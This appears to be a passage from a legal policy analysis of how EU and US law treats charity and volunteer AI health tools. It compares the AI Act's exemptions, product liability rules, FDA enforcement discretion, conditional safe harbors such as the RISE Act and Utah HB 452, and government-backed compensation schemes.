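Suppose a European university builds a tool that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The AI Act's open-source and research exemptions would each cover only part of this project. The finished tool is high-risk because Annex III lists emergency triage. It is probably also a medical device, and devices that need an outside body's assessment are always high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

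| Stage | What the university does | Which exemption applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lab study | Runs 20,000 old patient records through the tool | 2(8), and also 2(6) if research is the only purpose |
| Publication | Uploads the tool with a paper | 2(6) is doubtful and 2(12) fails because the tool is high-risk |
| Trial | Lets nurses use it on tonight's patients | None, but Article 60 allows testing under conditions |
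| Public service | Gives it to hospitals for free | None |

While a university is developing an AI tool in the lab, Article 2(8) is a safer exemption to rely on than Article 2(6) because it applies regardless of motive. Article 2(6) requires scientific research and development to be the tool's sole purpose, which a regulator could dispute if the grant application promised a working service for hospitals. Neither exemption releases the university from data protection law when it handles patient records.

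The high-risk duties apply to systems, so if the university uploads only the trained model, without an interface, it can argue that it has published a model and not a system. Wernick and Meding recommend this argument but admit it leaves some uncertainty. The argument would be much harder to make for a web page where anyone can type in symptoms and get a ranking.

Once nurses start using the tool, the university has to follow Article 60, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces in its original form. The university must get the national regulator to approve a testing plan, though approval can be tacit after 30 days. Patients must give informed consent and may withdraw. This rule is hard to apply in an emergency department, where some of the patients who most need triage are unconscious. The trial can last six months and be extended once by up to six more,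 and staff must be able to disregard or reverse the tool's recommendations. Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems, but the Omnibus extended it to regulated products, including medical devices. Other rules on medical trials still apply.

The university could instead test the tool in a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a regulator supervises the work. If the university follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined under the Act. In both cases, it remains liable for any harm to patients.

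The university has the same duties even if it offers the finished tool to hospitals for free. It is less clear when those duties begin, because the Omnibus sets different dates for Annex III systems and medical devices and doesn't expressly say which date applies to a tool that is both. A cautious university would prepare for the earlier date, December 2, 2027.

A tool already in lawful use by the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, however, it must comply by August 2, 2030. A tool built only for private charitable hospitals could therefore remain exempt for much longer, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives the hospitals a reason to keep an old and possibly worse version. A safe harbor that protects existing services should let them fix safety problems without losing that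 protection.

### Who pays an injured patient

The AI Act doesn't determine who compensates a patient whom the tool wrongly ranks as low priority. Recital 9 leaves existing compensation rights intact, so that depends mainly on product liability law and each country's negligence rules.

The EU has rewritten its product liability law in Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and it makes software a product, settling the question disputed in *Garcia*. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that anyone who offers an app or AI tool commercially will be liable without fault, as kettle manufacturers already are. Manufacturers can be liable for a faulty update, or for a missing security update while they still control the software. Five days before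 the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet sent its bill to parliament. Because a directive generally binds private parties only through national law, injured Austrians may have to wait for the new rules.

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable even if someone else built it. The directive covers injuries to people but not lost money, so it wouldn't help the resident who missed her appeal deadline, and neither would section 323.

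The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying it for a price or in exchange for personal data makes the activity commercial, though the personal-data rule has the same narrow exception for security, compatibility and interoperability as the AI Act's recital. The directive's recitals add that, in principle, a nonprofit that supplies open-source software isn't acting commercially. This is the closest these EU rules come to favoring charities, but a nonprofit can still lose the exclusion by behaving like a business.

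The diabetes charity may not be able to use the exclusion, because its chatbot runs on a proprietary model. It could instead argue that the directive doesn't cover the chatbot, since the directive applies only to products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide's factors, 100,000 conversations a year is hardly an occasional supply, which suggests commercial activity, but the charity doesn't intend to make money from the chatbot. It is hard to predict how courts will weigh these factors.

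Under the directive, a company that builds free software into a product is liable for defects in that software. Suppose the volunteer publishes her crisis detector as open-source code, and a company puts it into a counselling app that costs €10 a month. If the detector misses a warning sign and a user suffers a €200,000 injury, the user can recover the full amount from the company but has no claim against the volunteer under the directive. The user could still sue her for negligence under national law, since the directive doesn't replace ordinary fault rules.

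This is a sensible way to divide the risk because the company chose the component, could have tested it and earns income from the app, while the volunteer may not know that the company used her code. American drafters could copy the rule for open-weight models and free safety tools. But the rule does little for a person injured by a free service that a charity built with the free code, because there may be no commercial supplier to sue.

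The AI Act's exemptions can also make a lawsuit harder to win without barring it. Under the new directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. A patient could trigger this presumption by showing a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties. If an exemption means that those duties never applied to the system, the patient has to prove the defect by other means.

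### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The presumption would have applied to defendants who used AI for personal, non-professional purposes only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. This limit would have protected amateurs by making claims against them harder to prove, without barring those claims.

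The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports on a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Her answer overlooks the fact that the Act regulates safety and doesn't compensate anyone. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

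For now, a person who loses money because of a charity's chatbot generally has to rely on national law, without the proposed help in getting evidence or proving causation. The difficulty of proving a case gives small defendants some protection, whether or not they were careful.

### Open-source stewards

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Much of the economy depends on foundations that look after open-source software used by businesses but don't sell it. Treating these foundations as manufacturers might have driven them away, so the law created a middle category, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organization, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable.

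A steward has to write down and follow a cybersecurity policy, including a process for handling vulnerabilities, and cooperate with regulators who ask about risks. It also has to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent it takes part in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. It doesn't have to carry out a manufacturer's full assessment of the product, and regulators can't impose administrative fines on it. Most of the law applies from December 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether stewards will comply without the threat of fines.

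None of the three invented deployers is a steward. The volunteer is an individual, while the charity and the city run services for the public instead of supporting software that businesses use. But the category shows that a legislature can impose lighter duties than a manufacturer's. An equivalent for the diabetes charity might require it to have a written policy on dangerous topics, give users a working way to report bad answers, and tell the regulator about serious injuries.

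The Cyber Resilience Act defines stewards by their support for software, so an AI version would need a definition based on running a service. The Act's duties would also have to change because they concern security flaws, which engineers can usually reproduce and patch. A wrong insulin answer may appear in one conversation out of 10,000 and disappear when somebody asks the same question again, so the charity could not meet a duty to fix every reported error. It could more reasonably promise to investigate each report and block the topic in the meantime.

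## Borrowing from FDA enforcement discretion

European lawmakers wrote their exemptions into the AI Act, but the FDA often reaches a similar result without new legislation, through enforcement discretion. The agency can decline to enforce its review, registration and quality rules for a product that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which covers software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

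### A promise that binds nobody

The legal basis for FDA enforcement discretion is *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions, and the agency refused. The Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce, partly because the agency must choose how to use its limited resources. A patients' group therefore usually can't force the FDA to act against a dangerous chatbot.

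The Supreme Court left open whether judges could review a policy so broad that an agency had abandoned its duties. In 2019, after pediatricians and other health groups sued, a federal judge in Maryland threw out an FDA policy that postponed the review of e-cigarettes already on sale. FDA's device policies are probably safer from such challenges, because the statute expressly preserves the agency's power to "exercise enforcement discretion as to any device" (quoted in FDA's *General Wellness*, 2026).

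The FDA publishes its enforcement discretion policies as guidance documents. Each one carries a notice that it doesn't bind the agency or give anyone rights, so a charity that relies on a policy can't insist that it continue. A 2019 draft on decision support software included a category of low-risk devices for which the FDA would not enforce its requirements, but the final 2022 version dropped it, according to the National Law Review. On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance and its wellness policy without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of that size. The next day the agency withdrew a 2017 guidance on evaluating medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

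Software is much better protected from regulation when Congress has excluded it from the definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several types, including some decision support for clinicians and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA can't bring these back under device rules just by changing its policy. For decision support, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must issue a formal order, after public comment, finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

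### Decision support for clinicians

Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside the device definition only if it meets all four of the statute's criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
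3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Some of the boundaries are narrow. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyzes them fails the first criterion. Nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers count as professionals, but an unlicensed helpline volunteer doesn't.

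The main change in January 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA reads the third criterion as covering options for a clinician to weigh, not a specific instruction. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions the statute didn't contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency kept its reading but announced that it would not enforce device rules against single-recommendation software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This now covers a program that suggests one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement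 without going to Congress.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Software for urgent decisions still fails, because a clinician in a hurry can't check its reasoning and is more likely to trust it blindly. The guidance pairs each example of tolerated software with a similar product that the agency would regulate. For example, the FDA will leave alone a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine information, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

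### General wellness products

The wellness policy covers low-risk products intended only for general wellness. Makers can claim that these products help with things like sleep, stress or weight, without mentioning any disease. They can also claim that a healthy habit "may help living well with" a chronic condition such as type 2 diabetes, if medical experts generally accept the connection.

The 2026 version added noninvasive sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, if their makers intend them only for wellness. The FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, a fitness wearable maker, about a blood pressure feature, then dropped the matter in June after the company altered the feature, according to *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026).

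Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that lifestyle software unrelated to disease is outside the device definition by statute, while other wellness products depend on the agency's discretion. Software that mentions a disease probably depends on discretion too, since the guidance expressly states that a program that plays relaxing music is not a device, but doesn't say so about one that reminds people to avoid the sun to reduce their risk of skin cancer.

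The new text also contradicts itself by disqualifying products whose labeling or functions refer to specific diseases while elsewhere allowing a claim about type 2 diabetes. The disqualifying list follows a passage on sensors, so the FDA may have meant it only for them, but the wording isn't limited that way.

### A symptom checker and a sleep bot

Suppose the diabetes charity builds a symptom checker, first for patients and then for the nurses on its helpline, and the volunteer programmer builds a bot that gives advice on sleep.

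| Tool | Legal status | What keeps the FDA away |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist that suggests possible conditions to patients | Device | Agency policy |
| The same tool, with insulin doses | Device | Nothing |
| Possible causes for nurses to weigh, with sources | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Statute |
| One answer for nurses, where only one is appropriate | Device | Agency policy |
| Urgent alerts for nurses | Device | Nothing |
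| General sleep tips | Not a device | Statute |
| Sleep tips that "may help living well with anxiety" | Probably a device | Agency policy |
| Bot that claims to treat insomnia | Device | Nothing |

The FDA treats all software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. But its website lists examples that the agency leaves alone "at this time". These include a checklist of common symptoms that produces a list of possible conditions and advice on when to see a professional, and a questionnaire that recommends which type of health facility to visit. The charity's checker fits the checklist example if a patient ticks "thirst" and "blurred vision" and receives a list of possible explanations with advice to call a doctor.

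A chatbot that takes questions in the patient's own words is harder to classify. The only dated addition to the list is from 2016, long before today's chatbots, and a language model may go beyond the checklist. Under *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply?*, FDA generally exercises enforcement discretion for tools that help patients manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. But a bot that tells a patient how much insulin to take before dinner does the same thing as one of FDA's examples of regulated software, which calculates a mealtime dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and planned activity.

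The nurses' version could escape device status, because a nurse can spot a bad suggestion that a patient might follow. The obstacle is the fourth criterion, for which the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and its validation results, even if the software is proprietary. In one FDA example, a mammography tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites fails because doctors can't tell which inputs it considered, what drove a recommendation or whether its test data were independent of its training data. A charity that rents a model from a developer can't supply most of this information. It could limit its tool to matching symptoms to published guidelines and showing the nurse the relevant passage, which is closer to the examples that pass.

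The sleep bot's status depends on what the volunteer claims and what the bot does. Advice to keep regular hours and drink less coffee is ordinary wellness, but telling a user how many sleeping pills to take is treatment guidance, regardless of the claims on the bot's home page. Research can also change the bot's status. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* tells researchers that the people they study and the outcomes they measure matter, so a trial of whether the same bot relieves insomnia could become device research.

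The wellness rules can also make advice vaguer. A product may suggest seeing a professional when its readings fall outside the normal wellness range, but the notice can't name a disease. If the FDA applied that rule to a chatbot, the sleep bot could tell a man who snores loudly and falls asleep at his desk to see a doctor, but it couldn't tell him that he may have sleep apnea, even though hearing that might persuade him to go.

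### Generative AI for mental health

The FDA has not yet authorized a generative AI device for a mental health condition. The agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Michelle Tarver, the head of its device center, told the committee on November 6, 2025, that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorized was such a device. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), published on the website of a company that sells an app, reports that the list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 and still included none.

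The committee, whose advice doesn't bind the FDA, considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression in adults who aren't in therapy. Members thought it could help people in rural areas, but wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. The FDA then asked about a nonprescription version that would diagnose users itself. Members were more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and wanted long trials run by independent investigators.

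Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether wellness chatbots belong in a separate category. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, argued that well-designed generative products can remain low risk under the existing policy. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, answered that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

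Zuckerman's argument is the stronger one for a chatbot that will discuss anything. Under the FDA's test, a product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology that may endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. The last criterion could cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but the FDA plainly had physical hazards in mind. The agency tolerates software that offers diagnosed psychiatric patients a "Skill of the Day", which is much more limited than an open conversation with the volunteer's counselling tool. If she says the tool treats depression, it is a device that needs review, but if she says it helps with stress, it may pass as a wellness product while giving the same answers.

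In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterward. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes its approach, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency received hundreds of comments and on November 3 was still planning to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

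The FDA's TEMPO pilot program makes enforcement discretion conditional. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency exempts selected devices from some requirements that apply before sale, while their makers collect data on real patients through Medicare. Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, joined in July. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (Yesil Science, 2026), a secondhand account, names three more companies and cites critics who say that participants largely set their own safety limits. A charity that gives its chatbot away and never bills Medicare would probably struggle to join.

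### Patients and states can still sue

The FDA exercises enforcement discretion according to a product's risk, so a startup's symptom checklist gets the same treatment as a charity's. This discretion doesn't stop injured patients from suing or states from enforcing their own licensing or chatbot laws.

Full FDA premarket approval, by contrast, can block some lawsuits. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court has interpreted that rule in two cases about Medtronic products. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The company had sold it after showing the FDA that it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The Court let her sue, in part because the FDA had reviewed the pacemaker for equivalence, not safety. Such reviews took an average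 of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with full premarket approval burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that federal requirements barred his state-law negligence and strict liability claims, although patients can still sue over a breach of the federal requirements. At the advisory committee meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that makers of autonomous AI therapists could use FDA authorization to avoid liability in the same way. That risk depends on the type of review, and novel devices often go through a different process, De Novo, which *Riegel* did not address.

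A chatbot under enforcement discretion has no FDA approval to rely on. It may also be in a worse legal position than software that a statute excludes from the device definition, because the device rules still apply to it even though the FDA isn't enforcing them. Private individuals can't sue to enforce the federal device law, but an injured patient could argue in state court that the charity's failure to follow it is evidence of negligence. State courts differ on such arguments, and the charity would reply that the FDA itself considered the product low risk.

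### What a drafter would gain and lose

Enforcement discretion lets a regulator act quickly. The FDA changed two national policies in a day, while New York's chatbot bill has been pending since April 2025. A regulator can also reverse a mistake without waiting for a legislature, which is much harder to do with an immunity like Section 230. The FDA's paired examples are also worth copying. A safe harbor for health chatbots could protect explanations of how to store insulin but not dose calculations, and give the volunteer and her lawyer a dozen such pairs.

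A state attorney general could use the same method. Under the amended New York Senate bill, only the attorney general could enforce the ban on chatbots that impersonate professionals. A published list of tolerated uses would therefore remove nearly all of the practical risk under that law, but it would not affect negligence suits.

This uncertainty matters most to organizations that plan years ahead. A foundation funding a three-year project can't be sure the policy will last three months. A drafter could reduce the problem by requiring a year's notice before a regulator withdraws a policy, except where users are in immediate danger, and by ruling out penalties for conduct that took place while the policy was in force.

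Enforcement discretion also doesn't compensate injured people. The FDA doesn't require volunteer makers to carry insurance, so a judgment against one may be uncollectible. A legislature could require more in return for liability protection, as Utah has done by offering suppliers of mental health chatbots a conditional defense to some claims.

Enforcement discretion can be reversed, but the lack of data on harm makes that less useful. The wellness policy waives the duty to report injuries along with the rest of the device rules. NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) advises makers to use testing standards and keep a quality system anyway, but nobody checks whether they do.

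Suppose that 20 charities run chatbots like the hypothetical one, which causes one serious harm a year with safeguards and four without. If five of the charities skip the safeguards, those five cause 20 of the group's 35 serious harms a year. Each charity would know about four at most, and the regulator might hear of none, in which case it would have no reason to withdraw the policy or investigate those five. A drafter can avoid this by waiving review before launch but keeping the duty to report serious injuries. Reporting costs a small charity much less than a clinical trial.

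## Attaching conditions or making someone else pay

A provider that relies on FDA enforcement discretion has few duties, and a user it injures gets no help recovering the cost. Some lawmakers have tried to add duties by protecting providers only if they test, disclose or file a safety plan. Others have tried to help injured users by preserving their claims and having the government, an industry fund or the company that trained the model pay.

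### Protection in return for good conduct

None of the four texts discussed here was written for charities. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act; U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis, covers AI tools that licensed professionals use. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 covers catastrophes involving the largest models (PPC Land, 2026). Utah's House Bill 452, which took effect in May 2025, covers mental health chatbots and is the only one of the four that became law. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI at the White House, proposed a system of private certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

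| Scheme | Who gets protection | What they must do | Who checks | How they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developers, including anyone offering a product under their own name | Publish a model card and instructions; tell professionals the tool's limits | Nobody in advance; a court if someone sues | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or a late update that causes the harm |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing to train | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Mostly nobody; some developers certify compliance to the attorney general | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
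| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Write, file and follow a safety policy; keep records | A court or agency, once someone brings a case | Breaking the filed policy |
| Ball's proposal | AI developers that opt in | Meet a private body's safety standards | The private body each year, under government license | Losing the certificate, gross negligence, recklessness or deceit |

The RISE Act treats anyone who makes an AI product available under their own name as a developer, whoever built the underlying technology, so the diabetes charity counts as one. But its chatbot for patients gets no immunity, because the Act covers only errors that occur when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. The version for helpline nurses might be covered, if a caller counts as the nurse's client. The volunteer's counselling tool would not be, since her users talk to the software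 directly.

To get the immunity, the charity would have to publish a model card, a technical document on the product's training data, tests, uses and limits. It would also have to publish the hidden instructions that steer the chatbot's answers. A charity that rents a model can publish its own instructions and test results, but it rarely knows what data the developer trained on. The instructions could also show a determined user how to get around the safeguards, and the bill allows redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety.

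The duty to update gives patients limited protection. If the charity discovers on March 1 that its tool confuses two types of insulin, it has until March 31 to update its documents. A patient harmed on March 20 can't use the missing warning to defeat the immunity, and would have to show that the charity was reckless. A patient harmed on April 10 can use it, but only by proving that the late update caused the injury. Thirty days is reasonable for revising a document but too long to leave nurses unaware of a dosing fault. A better clause would require the charity to warn nurses immediately and allow it 30 days to update the documents.

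The bill handles withholding better than most. Its definition of an error includes a "material omission", so it would protect the charity against the claims Gringras expects over what a chatbot left out. An injured caller could still sue the nurse. But a nurse who reasonably trusted a well-documented tool was not negligent, so the caller would recover nothing from anyone. The bill was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but that date passed without a vote.

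### The Illinois fight over catastrophic harm

SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer could satisfy the bill by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. It could also redact parts of its published documents, and the bill did not require an independent auditor to review the rest.

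PPC Land reports that OpenAI testified for the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its Global Affairs team, argued that a patchwork of state rules could create friction without improving safety, and that state laws can work if they lead toward a common federal system. Anthropic opposed the bill. The law professor Gabriel Weil objected that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said that 90% of Illinois residents in its poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As he describes it, the question left out the exemption's conditions, so the poll is poor evidence of what residents think about a conditional one.

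The sponsor, State Senator Bill Cunningham, told Politico in April 2026, as a committee deadline approached, that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief for AI developers.

A charity had little to gain from SB 3444. A wrong insulin dose would almost certainly fall outside the definition of critical harm, and the shield protected developers, while the charity didn't train the model. In a mass-casualty case involving a charity's system, the shield could have left the charity worse off, because it would have removed the developer from the lawsuit but not the deployer.

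### Utah's filed safety policy

Utah's law fits the volunteer's counselling tool much more closely. It applies to generative AI that holds conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a therapist, if the supplier presents it as able to help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe it can. The supplier must tell users they are talking to a machine and faces limits on selling their data.

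Suppliers can also earn an affirmative defense, which the defendant must raise and prove. The supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the state, follow it, and keep records of how the chatbot was built. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the supplier tests the chatbot before and after launch, how users can report harmful conversations, and what happens when a user is in immediate danger. The testing must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human, but there is no agreed way to measure that. A programmer working alone would also first have to find a therapist willing to help.

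Under the law, a supplier loses the defense by breaking its own policy, so its lawyer will want the policy to promise as little as possible. Suppose the volunteer promises to review every reported conversation within an hour and takes three hours to review one. She has broken her policy, but a supplier that promised to review reports "promptly" and took the same time probably hasn't. A statute can reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for review times and tests.

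The defense is also narrow. It is in the part of Utah's code that regulates licensed professions and is aimed at claims of unlawful or unprofessional practice. It probably wouldn't apply if a family sued for ordinary negligence. Filing a policy doesn't mean the state has approved it, so a volunteer would still have to prove in a hearing or in court that the policy was adequate and that she followed it.

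### Certification by a private body

Ball's proposal would take that question away from the courts. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, used a similar structure.

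A certificate would help a small defendant because it is easy to show a judge at the start of a case, while the adequacy of the defendant's testing is not. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, since the developers they audit also pay them. Ball relies on the commission's power to revoke licenses to prevent this, which works only if the commission finds out about bad audits before somebody gets hurt.

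Protection against misuse claims is wrong for the diabetes charity, because a patient who follows a wrong answer about insulin hasn't misused anything. The charity would need certification that covers ordinary errors. With $50,000 to spare, it could pay for a $30,000 audit only if certification cut its insurance and defense bill from $150,000 to $20,000 or less. Twenty charities could save money by using the same tested chatbot and sharing one audit, though each would still need checks on its own instructions and leaflets.

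An insurer can do some of the certifier's work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that requiring AI companies to carry insurance would push insurers to work out how large the risks are. An insurer has a better reason than a certifier to look closely, because it loses money if it misjudges a client. The insurer also pays the injured person, which is the purpose of the recovery clause in the Volunteer Protection Act.

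### Clinics that the government insures

Community health centers are nonprofit or public clinics that receive federal grants to treat people in poor or underserved areas. They once spent a good part of those grants on malpractice insurance. Since the 1990s, Congress has let the government treat approved centers and their staff as federal employees for malpractice claims. A patient who receives careless treatment sues the United States instead of the center, and the Treasury pays. Volunteers at free clinics can get the same coverage, and since 2010 so can those clinics' employees, contractors and board members.

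Coverage lasts a year, so every center must reapply annually to the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the program. It must show that it has policies to reduce the risk of malpractice and has checked its clinicians' licenses, references, fitness and history of claims. The agency also asks for evidence such as staff training, risk assessments and systems for tracking referrals and test results. A center with past claims must have cooperated in defending them and corrected whatever went wrong. A free clinic applies on behalf of its volunteers, can't bill insurers, and must give patients written notice of the limits on the volunteers' liability.

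In return, patients must first file a claim with the Department of Health and Human Services, and can go to court only if it rejects the claim or fails to resolve it within six months. A judge decides the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages. Patients still have to prove negligence. But the defendant can always pay, and a user of the volunteer's counselling tool couldn't count on that.

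The cost has been modest for the amount of care provided. About 1,400 centers treat more than 30 million patients a year, and recent spending laws have allowed up to $120 million a year for their claims. That is at most about $4 a patient, or $86,000 a center, and actual payments vary from year to year. Free clinics have had a separate allowance of $1 million.

This is the best existing model for a careful charity, because it spares the charity the insurance bill and still lets injured people bring claims. Suppose a state offered the same cover to the 20 charities with health chatbots, five of which skip the safeguards. Those five cause 20 serious harms a year at $200,000 each, so the state would owe $4 million for their negligence. The other 15 charities cause 15 harms, but the state would owe nothing for these if courts made no mistakes. Screening out the five careless charities would therefore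 save the state nearly all of the money.

Screening is the hard part because a chatbot has no license for the agency to check, as a doctor does, and the vendor may change the model a month after the application. The scope of the cover would also need rewriting. It applies to injuries from medical "or related functions", and in *Ford v. Sandhills Medical Foundation* (2024) the Fourth Circuit held that keeping patient data secure was not one of them. A center in that circuit would therefore not be covered for a leak of chatbot conversations.

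The law that allows these suits against the United States excludes claims arising from misrepresentation, which is a problem for advice services. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court read the exclusion to cover careless misstatements and barred a claim by a house buyer who had relied on a negligent federal appraisal. Malpractice suits usually survive the exclusion because they concern treatment. But if a resident misses a benefits deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, her claim looks much more like the house buyer's. A state that copies the federal scheme for advice services should leave the exclusion out.

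### Compensation without proving fault

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program goes further and does not require claimants to prove carelessness. Congress created it in 1986 after a wave of lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), parents were filing more than 200 suits a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the remaining one estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

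An excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents now pays for the program, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the government, and specialist judges called special masters decide it. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. If the injury matches, the law presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. The award covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program also pays the lawyers of people who lose, if their claims were reasonable.

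The program has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. Contested claims can take years, but nearly half of the decided claims have ended in payment. Claimants may reject an award and sue the manufacturer, though *Bruesewitz* ruled out claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program has a much poorer record. It covers products such as pandemic vaccines and treatments, whose makers have immunity under the PREP Act. Claimants must file within one year of receiving the product and supply strong medical evidence that it caused the injury. Officials in the health department decide claims, with no appeal to a court. The program pays nothing for pain and suffering or legal fees, and covers medical bills and lost income only after other insurance has paid. By mid-2025 it had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products and had paid a few dozen.

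Both programs protect manufacturers, so their results differ mostly because of deadlines, the standard of proof, legal fees and the right to go to court. A legislator who promises that a fund will replace lawsuits against charities should have to show which of the two programs the fund would resemble.

A vaccine-style table fits chatbot injuries badly. Doctors know roughly how soon a vaccine reaction appears, but a depressed user's decline may have many causes. A narrow table might still work for drug doses. If the transcript shows that the chatbot recommended three times a safe dose of insulin and the hospital treated the user for low blood sugar that night, it seems fair to presume that the chatbot caused the injury. An equivalent entry for a chatbot that failed to mention a possible tumor would be hard to write. Legislators would also have to decide who pays into such a fund, perhaps AI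 companies through a levy.

### Holding the developer liable

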